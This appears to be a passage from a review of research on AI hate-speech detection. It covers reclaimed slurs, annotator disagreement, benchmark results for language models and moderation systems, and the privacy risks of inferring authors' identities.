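Stating the author's identity in the prompt did little to improve the classification of posts by members of the targeted group. It helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, but Llama 2's precision on these posts was 0.19 with the plain prompt and 0.18 with the identity prompt. Stating identity helped much more with outsiders' posts, where Llama 2's recall rose from 54% to 80%. Llama 2 apparently became more likely to flag a slur as harmful when the prompt said the author was an outsider, but no less likely when it said the author was a member.

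The solved examples did reduce false flags. If 15.5% of the tested posts were harmful, the published precision and recall imply that Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 70% of members' harmless posts with the plain prompt, 77% with the identity prompt and 22% with the examples. GPT-3.5's rate fell from about 81% to 37%. Mistral's false flags also fell, but its recall dropped from 65% to 28%, so it was mostly just flagging fewer posts. The experiment added the examples and the reasoning together, so it can't show which of them helped. All three models are obsolete, and current models may not need the examples or the reasoning.

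#### Posts that make the author's group clear

Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on 464 posts whose wording showed that the writer belonged to the targeted community, with a highest F1 of 0.24. They conclude that the models don't use such clues effectively.

That conclusion is doubtful, because F1 falls when harmful posts become rare. The published recall figures are consistent with only about 15 of the 464 posts being harmful, in which case a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 0.06. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 59% of the harmless posts in this set, Llama 2 45% and Mistral 28%, compared with about 81%, 70% and 38% for members' posts in general. The models probably did use the clues, but not nearly enough, since these rates are still far too high for a platform.

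### Community members disagree too

Dorn's annotators agreed well about members' posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Agreement was much lower in IYKYK, for which Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs targeting Black people, gay people and women. Twenty-one people from the communities that have reclaimed these slurs labelled the posts, with six to nine people per slur. The researchers recruited the annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, so the annotators knew more about AI than most social media users.

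The annotators said whether each slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, did not exceed 0.33 on any question. Its average across the questions was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black slur.

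Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. One tweet said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought the tweet was nonsense. Some posts used the anti-gay slur in its British sense of a cigarette, and some used the slur against women to mean a dog.

Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed differences that more context wouldn't remove. A trans interviewee didn't use the anti-gay slur because they saw it as a word reclaimed by cisgender gay men and themselves as an outsider to it. Another said that in some countries outside the United States the slur against women is used mainly to attack women, while an interviewee familiar with American usage described it as misogynistic but often flippant. Both people interviewed about the anti-Black slur thought that only Black people should use it, a view they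 had formed through their communities and by learning the word's history.

#### How much the author matters for each slur

Chance and colleagues conclude that author identity influenced reporting decisions more for the anti-gay slur and the slur against women, and that for the anti-Black slur, annotators relied more on whether the use was derogatory. They base this on how often a decision-tree model used each piece of information to predict whether an annotator would report a post. A separate analysis of when the author's identity changed a decision found no statistically significant results.

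Their comparison with Perspective suggests that identity mattered a lot for the anti-Black slur as well. Perspective gives a post the same score regardless of who wrote it. The table shows the average gap between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post.

| Slur | If the author is a member | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Anti-gay | 0.31 | 0.30 |
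| Against women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's score stays the same, so the change from 0.42 to 0.14 must come from the annotators. The share who would report a post with the anti-Black slur must have changed by at least 28 percentage points on average when the imagined author changed. For the other two slurs, the minimum change is only 1 and 4 points, though the actual changes may be larger. The decision-tree count can miss such an effect because it measures how often the model uses a fact, not how much the fact changes the prediction.

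Perspective came closest to scoring every post that used the anti-Black slur as if its author were an outsider. It scored all of these posts at 0.40 or higher, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

### Eight possible replacements for Perspective

With Perspective closing, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether newer systems do better on the same 300 posts. It tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, and used Perspective as a baseline. Of the systems tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are now well behind current models.

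Each system had to classify a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The models that can write text also labelled the context, such as a quotation or sarcasm, and gave a short reason. Three moderation systems can't answer the question directly, so Chance and Chang converted their outputs, for example by counting a post that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe as "derogatory". WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but this is a harsh test for it because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots.

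#### Agreement close to chance

Chance and Chang compared the verdicts with the annotators' majority labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Annotators labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed. A model that labelled a random 59% as reclaimed would agree with them on about 52% of posts. A model that agreed on 60% would have a kappa of (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, and a negative value means agreement is worse than chance.

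Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the anti-Black slur, where Llama 3.1 had the only positive value, 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would give 59% accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models.

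Chance and Chang say that the systems serve Black users worst. The low kappa for the anti-Black slur is weak evidence for this, because the annotators barely agreed with each other either. When Chance and colleagues combined the two kinds of reclamation into one label, as this test does, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and −0.03 for the anti-Black slur. The models tended to agree least with the majority labels where those labels were least reliable. A different group of Black annotators might have produced quite different majority labels, so even an excellent model could have scored near zero.

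The content the systems flagged is better evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and anti-gay slurs at high rates and nearly always categorized them as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for a personal characteristic, which a friendly greeting doesn't do.

#### Adding definitions

Chance and Chang used a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and described the eight possible contexts. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, they instead added to its hate speech policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

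| System | Type | Effect of the addition on F1 for reclaimed posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | rose |
| Gemma 2 | general-purpose | rose |
| Llama 3.1 | general-purpose | fell |
| WildChat model | general-purpose | fell |
| Omni-Moderation | moderation | rose |
| ShieldGemma | moderation | rose from 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | moderation | not tested |
| WildGuard | moderation | not tested |

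The definitions changed the models' explanations more clearly than their decisions. Explanations written without them mentioned emojis, hashtags or an affectionate tone, while those written with them repeated the prompt's words "pride", "camaraderie" and "low opinion" for all three slurs. The word "reclamatory", which only the longer prompt contained, even became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A moderator might conclude from these explanations that the model had applied the definition carefully when it had only repeated the wording.

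The models' accuracy at naming the context also changed unevenly. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41% overall but fell from 41% to 23% for the slur against women. The WildChat model's accuracy fell from 28% to 5% because it began to use only three of the eight categories.

The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had done when they labelled the posts. The short prompt didn't mention the author. Some of the improvement in GPT-4o and Gemma 2 may therefore come from this assumption rather than the definitions. Testing a third prompt with only the assumption would separate the two effects.

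#### Why ShieldGemma's score rose

ShieldGemma gives each post a probability of breaking the policy, and Chance and Chang counted a post as derogatory if the probability exceeded 0.50. The added statement lowered the probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts and most of the posts were reclaimed, flagging fewer posts of both kinds raised its F1.

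The average makes the change look more selective than it was for individual slurs. For the anti-Black slur, the probability fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the slur against women, it fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The new F1 of 0.64 is also lower than that of a system that never flags anything. Such a system treats every post as reclaimed, which gives a precision of 59%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.74. A platform that judged the new policy by F1 alone could therefore mistake weaker protection against derogatory posts for a better understanding of reclaimed slurs.

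### Inferring membership from a profile

Platforms usually don't know whether an author belongs to the targeted group, but they do have the author's profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held in early 2026, in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+-related terms in Italian, Spanish and English posts. To test whether profile text helps, the organizers also let teams enter systems that used the author's biography for Italian and Spanish.

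The biographies mostly didn't help. In 24 comparisons of the same system with and without them, including the organizers' baseline, macro-F1 fell in 15 and rose in 9. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss 0.15. Teams with large losses attributed them to noise from biographies that contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

The dataset may also have limited how much biographies could help. In the Italian test posts, some forms of one slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were not reclaimed. A classifier could therefore do well from vocabulary alone. Many of those uses of "trans" were probably neutral, so "not reclaimed" in this competition doesn't mean hateful.

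Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, went further and built a system that infers whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. It works in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, reads a tweet and its author's biography. It answers 1 if it thinks the author belongs to the community and 0 if not, using the content, the writing style and anything else it considers relevant.
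2. A smaller model learns to reproduce these answers from the same text. This gives it an internal representation of signs of membership, *h*_user.
3. Another small model represents the text for detecting reclaimed slurs, *h*_text. The system combines the two representations with a learned weight *g*, which can differ for each post and each part of the representation:

*h* = *g* × *h*_text + (1 − *g*) × *h*_user

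When *g* is close to 1, the verdict depends mainly on the text model. When it is close to 0, signs of membership dominate.

The additional model did not measurably improve performance. In the team's own tests, macro-F1 was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier given the same tweets and biographies. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the competition, the team's better Italian entry scored 0.86, about 4 points below the organizers' baseline, and its better Spanish entry roughly matched the baseline.

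One of the system's serious errors was to classify as reclaimed a tweet that used slurs for gay people and hoped that the coronavirus would "clean up" among them. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signs of the user's membership in the targeted community may have outweighed the hostile text, but they couldn't establish the cause.

### Privacy, outing and false claims

Tedeschini and Fasulo say that their labels are only training signals and don't claim to identify anyone. But they ask DeepSeek directly whether the user belongs to the LGBT community. A platform that used this method would estimate the sexuality or gender identity of people who may never have disclosed it. Dorn and colleagues note that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can harm them, especially if they hide it for their safety. A stored estimate creates that risk if it leaks, an employee looks it up or a government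 demands it.

A platform could try to correct for bias against African American English by detecting the dialect, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that dialect detection can become a proxy for race. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting author identity to improve hate speech detection because such predictions support surveillance.

Wrong estimates would also undermine the benefit. Suppose members of a group write 200 of 1,000 posts that contain a slur, and the system identifies members and outsiders correctly 80% of the time. It would recognize 160 of the members' posts but also attribute 160 outsiders' posts to members, so half of the posts it treated leniently would come from outsiders. The members' other 40 posts would face the stricter standard. Their writers would probably include many of the members who keep their identity private, and they would have to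 choose between disclosing it and losing posts.

A platform can avoid inferring users' identities by relying on what they say about themselves, but it can't easily verify these statements, and a hostile user can lie. Even a true statement doesn't rule out an attack, since members of the targeted group also use slurs against each other. The case for inferring identity is weak, because profile information has so far raised macro-F1 by at most about 3 points and has often lowered it.

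Chance and Chang recommend automating only decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers will still disagree about some posts, as the annotators did, but they can read the conversation and see whether the person addressed laughed or objected. The platform doesn't have to record anyone's identity for them to do this.

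## Judging from the target community's point of view

Like human reviewers, the annotators whose labels train and test a detector read posts in light of their own backgrounds. Suppose ten annotators read this post about Travellers, a traditionally nomadic community in Ireland and Britain: "Funny how the bikes disappear whenever the caravans turn up." The two Travellers among them call it hateful because it repeats an old accusation that their community steals. The other eight see a harmless joke, so the majority label is "not hateful", although both annotators from the targeted group objected.

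More annotators wouldn't help if the mix stayed the same. Many datasets use three per post. If researchers draw them at random from a large pool in which 20% are Travellers, and everyone votes as above, the post gets the hateful label only when at least two of the three are Travellers:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

The dataset would therefore record the Travellers' view about one time in ten. The other nine times, a model trained on the dataset learns that the post is harmless, and a benchmark counts flagging the post as an error.

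*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of the group a post targets are usually well placed to judge it, because they suffer the harm and have the most relevant experience of it. The researchers trained one model to predict whom a text targets and another to predict how a particular person would rate it, from 0 (not offensive) to 4. Giving the second model the person's demographics and answers to a short survey cut its average error from 0.88 to 0.69. The survey asked, for example, whether the person had ever been a target of toxic content. Survey answers alone worked as well as demographics alone (0.79 for each), so it may be possible to model people's views without asking about their race or sexuality.

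### Where annotators disagree

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report that annotators disagreed about 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, annotators were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". In the rest, at least one annotator thought the post was normal. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by at least half, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places, so carelessness probably doesn't explain that split.

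A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels was 80% accurate on unanimous posts and 58% accurate on disputed ones. Training on the share of votes for each label made no real difference. Predicting each annotator separately and averaging the predictions lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that researchers have to address the problem when they collect the labels. But the accuracy test counts the majority label as correct, so a model that had learned the outvoted annotators' views would score lower for it. HateXplain also doesn't include its annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can tell how often the outvoted person belonged to the targeted group.

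Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected that information in *ModelCitizens* from 828 people in the United States, who rated 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In these disagreements, outsiders more often saw toxicity where members didn't, especially in posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. Posts about Asian people were the only ones where outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. The Traveller example, where outsiders miss the harm, therefore shows the kind of disagreement that is less common in this dataset.

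Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, because each panel had only three annotators and agreement among all annotators was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group). Comparing two panels from the same group would show how much is due to chance.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of labels and tested it against the group members' verdicts. It was 75.2% accurate after training on members' labels, 72.3% on outsiders' and 74.9% on both combined. The difference between training on members' labels alone and on both is only about two of the 669 test posts, so including members' labels mattered more than excluding outsiders'.

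### Three ways to ask a model for the group's view

A platform can't ask three Travellers about every post, so researchers have tried to get their likely view from a language model.

- A *persona prompt* asks the model for the label that, say, an Irish Traveller would give.
- A *value profile* describes what someone cares about. A language model writes it from judgements the person has already made. It might say that this reader tolerates rude jokes but objects when a joke presents a community as criminal. The detector receives this description with the post.
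- A *group estimate* is the model's answer to the question of what percentage of a group would object. The operator decides how high the percentage must be before the post counts as hateful.

A persona prompt is the easiest to write, but it gives the model only an identity, and the model may fill in the rest with stereotypes. Value profiles can capture differences between two Travellers, but only if both have already judged some posts. A group estimate can show that a community is divided, which a single label hides.

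### How much detail to put in a persona

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (July 2026), Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim tested every combination of eight facts about an annotator, from age and race to the importance of religion in their life. In the prompt, they asked how a person with those characteristics would rate a comment's toxicity on a five-point scale. The comments came from the collection that Fleisig and colleagues had used for ratings. They measured agreement with the real annotator using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

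| Model | No persona | Best persona | Facts in the best persona | All eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.271 | importance of religion | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.299 | LGBTQ status, race | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.294 | age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion | 0.240 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.323 | LGBTQ status, political affiliation | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.100 | – | – | 0.072 |

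Personas with one to three facts improved agreement in four of the five models. The full set of facts did worse than the best short persona in every case, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that too much detail hurts. Compared with no persona, however, the full set was significantly worse only for DeepSeek, and it was significantly better for Qwen.

The comparison also favours short personas. There are 28 possible pairs of facts and 56 possible sets of three, but only one set of eight, so short personas have many more chances to score well by luck. An operator would have to choose the facts using one set of comments and test them on another. A poor choice can lower the score, as adding only the annotator's age or only their gender did for all five models, though not always significantly.

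Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that a demographic fact helps when the groups it distinguishes react to the same words. By their measure, people of different races agreed fairly well about which words signal toxicity, while men and women slightly disagreed. This explanation is puzzling, because a persona has little to add if all groups react alike. For Qwen, which started from a very low score, part of the gain may come from a more detailed instruction, as it probably did for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment with target groups. Giving the model a random annotator's details would test this.

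The gains didn't carry over well to a related task. On Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, three of the five models did best with no persona. Even the best toxicity score, 0.323, is low, so these small models don't predict a person's ratings well from a few facts about that person.

### Combining several prompts

If no single persona prompt works everywhere, an operator can run several and learn how to combine their answers. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, tried this in January with posts from Social Bias Frames, which records each annotator's race and gender. They defined eight personas, such as "Black woman" and "Asian man", and tried to predict what annotators matching each persona had said. Each model judged every post with four prompts:

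1. The *default* prompt defines offensiveness and mentions no persona.
2. The *persona* prompt also tells the model to imagine being that person.
3. The *value profile* prompt contains a description that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from 14 of the group's judgements, half of them "offensive", on posts that annotators had disagreed about.
4. The *optimized persona* prompt starts from the persona prompt. GPT-4o criticizes and rewrites it according to how well it works on 100 labelled posts.

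A small classifier called a support vector machine (SVM) then turns the four yes-or-no answers into a verdict. Four answers can form only 16 patterns, so the SVM in effect learns which verdict usually fits each pattern for that model and persona. For example, it might learn to follow the default prompt's answer when the other three disagree.

The table shows how often each method was significantly better or worse than the default prompt, across 64 combinations of eight models and eight personas.

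| Method | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 34 | 7 |
| Value profile | 42 | 8 |
| Optimized persona | 43 | 5 |
| SVM on all four | 58 | 0 |

The SVM also beat the best simple majority vote in 29 combinations and lost in 2, even though the researchers had used the test data to choose the prompts for that vote. The gains were uneven. With Llama 3.1 70B, the SVM raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.82 for Asian men and from 0.68 to 0.74 for Asian women, but F1 for Black women stayed at 0.70.

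Hispanic women annotators labelled 65% of their posts offensive, more than any other group, yet persona prompts made the models call posts offensive less often. Adding their value profile made predictions significantly worse in six of the eight models.

This method still needs human annotators, because the SVM learned from 20% of each group's labels. That is about 6,400 labels for white women but only about 94 for Native American men. The method also needs four model runs for every post. The personas describe the people who judged a post rather than the group it attacked, so a Black woman's label might concern a joke about Jews. The results show that learned combinations can better predict a demographic group's judgements, but they don't separate out the posts aimed at that group.

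### Estimating the share of a group that would object

Amin, Tian and colleagues (April 2026) argued in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a group's average view should be easier to predict than one member's, because individual differences partly cancel out. They also tested when a model estimates that average better than people do.

The study used 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether each comment was toxic to them, and the share of each group that said yes counted as the correct answer. Other people and various language models then estimated these shares without seeing any of the answers. The models' prompts followed the instructions that people received.

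The analysis divides the error of an average of *k* estimates into three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*

*Bias* is the average tendency to guess too high or too low. *V* is how much individual estimates vary around that tendency, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Only the last part shrinks as *k* grows. Asking more people helps at first because their estimates vary widely, but asking a model again changes little because it gives nearly the same estimate each time. If the model is biased, it will be consistently wrong.

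When each gave one estimate per comment, the three GPT models in the main comparison had smaller errors than a single person for all three gender groups, even when people were estimating the views of their own gender. People tended to underestimate how many would object. A single model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women who judged the comment for themselves.

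Matching the accuracy of four women's averaged answers is a modest result. If 70% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers has a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 4), or about 23 percentage points. A model that is only as accurate could easily put the comment on the wrong side of a 50% threshold. The result still matters for datasets that rely on three annotators per post, because their labels are just as unreliable as a measure of what the group thinks.

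#### The prompt ladder

Amin and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt, each adding to the last. The first contained only the comment and the question. The second added definitions of five kinds of toxic content, such as threats and insults. The third added descriptions of five levels, from "very healthy" to "very toxic", and the fourth added three example comments with the true percentages. For GPT-OSS-120B, the error generally fell as the prompt grew, mainly because the bias changed. For GPT-5.1, adding the examples made the estimates worse.

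Turning on the models' reasoning mode often made them less accurate too. For example, 89% of non-binary annotators found a comment calling men trash toxic, but Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment didn't target non-binary people and estimated 42%. It had switched from predicting people's reactions to applying its own rule about toxicity, a change that Amin and colleagues call *criterion drift*. This lowered some models' estimates, which improved those that had been too high but worsened those that were already too low.

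#### Whether the model knows the group or only the comment

A model could score well by estimating how toxic a comment seems to people in general and giving almost the same number for every group. Amin and colleagues tested for this by comparing the predicted difference between two groups on each comment with the real difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views and 0.34 for the best model, not a significant difference. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human estimates but close to zero for several models with reasoning turned on, including Qwen3 32B (0.07) and GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting (0.08). Those models mostly estimated how toxic a comment seemed in general, rather than how the two groups' views of it differed.

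Models also often estimated the views of narrower groups less accurately. On a second dataset, of conversations with a chatbot, the errors of all 16 models grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models estimated the views of young men with little education better than those of young people in general. An operator therefore has to check the estimates for each community separately.

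### Simulation and consultation

Critics of simulated views worry first about stereotypes. A model's information about Travellers comes largely from text, much of which outsiders may have written. The failures on non-binary people and Hispanic women show that the problem occurs in practice. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a model's evidence about a small group may be sparse or skewed by stereotypes.

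A persona also represents a community as having one opinion, but members often disagree, as community annotators did about reclaimed slurs. A group estimate only partly avoids this problem. If 40% of Travellers would object to the post about bikes, someone still has to make a policy decision about whether 40% is enough.

The most serious objection is that even an accurate simulation gives a community no power. Its members can't change the definition of hate speech, reject the question or point out that the answer is wrong. Amin and colleagues accept that direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy when the stakes are high. They also needed real people to measure the simulation's accuracy, so a platform that stopped consulting the community could no longer check the simulation.

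But consultation takes money and can harm the people it is supposed to help. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from targeted communities, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats does psychological harm. They ask for fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental-health support. Suvarna and colleagues paid at least $16 an hour and provided warnings and a guide to mental-health resources. Amin and colleagues paid less than $9 an hour and recruited only 97 non-binary participants. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025), a survey of research on replies to hate speech, lists lack of funding and contacts as barriers. In one project it covers, the researchers used crowdworkers because they had no direct access to staff at relevant organizations.

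A model's estimates of the community's view are therefore most defensible for choosing which posts community members should see. The model could select posts where its estimate differs from the platform's verdict, so that members have far fewer posts to read. Members' own judgements should still supply the labels used to test the detector.

### Datasets built with the people affected

Outside English-speaking countries, researchers often have to find annotators themselves. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, trained native speakers because crowdwork platforms had too few of them. *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (2024) describes a similar collection, for which people who knew the language and the local forms of hate gathered or wrote the examples. However, *AfriHate* still set its labels by majority vote, so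 using annotators with local knowledge doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect the targeted group's view.

The Uli dataset from India gave affected people a larger role. For *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) first held interviews and group discussions with more than 30 people working on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Activists and researchers then helped define gendered abuse and labelled between 7,600 and 8,000 posts in each of three languages, Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. According to Vaidya, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*, people who received abuse described constant fatigue, panic and anxiety.

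The activists supplied slurs and offensive phrases, which the team used to search Twitter. The team also collected replies to prominent women and tweets from known abusers, for a total of about 1.3 million tweets. Four researchers of marginalized genders spent three months labelling small batches and revising the guidelines. Outside annotators then practised in pairs and discussed their disagreements. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) calls such consultation an underused way to find out why annotators disagree. Here it revealed that annotators had each imagined a different situation, because the team had removed the usernames that showed whom a tweet addressed.

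The team therefore split the question about abuse in two, based on whether the post addressed a person of marginalized gender. A general insult might count as gendered abuse only if the post addressed such a person. These are the Krippendorff's alpha scores for the final questions.

| Question | Indian English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered abuse if not directed at a person of marginalized gender | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
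| Gendered abuse if directed at such a person | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Explicit or aggressive language | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Even committed, trained annotators with experience of the problem often disagreed, most of all about abuse directed at someone like them. Arora and colleagues released each annotator's labels separately so that others could study the disagreement. However, most posts had only one annotator, so disagreement can be studied only in the rest.

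The work was demanding, and sixteen of the twenty annotators finished. They were paid per post and could leave whenever they wanted. All but one, who asked to stay anonymous, are co-authors of the paper. The team says it found little guidance on fair pay for such experts, and doubts its core team could have included speakers of every language if it had covered ten languages instead of three.

The activists' definition also reflects the tool they were helping to build, a browser extension that hides abuse from the person who installs it. They didn't mind if the extension hid too much, and they wanted it to catch posts that platforms allow. A platform that used these labels to delete posts for everyone would apply a standard the annotators had set for filtering what they see themselves.
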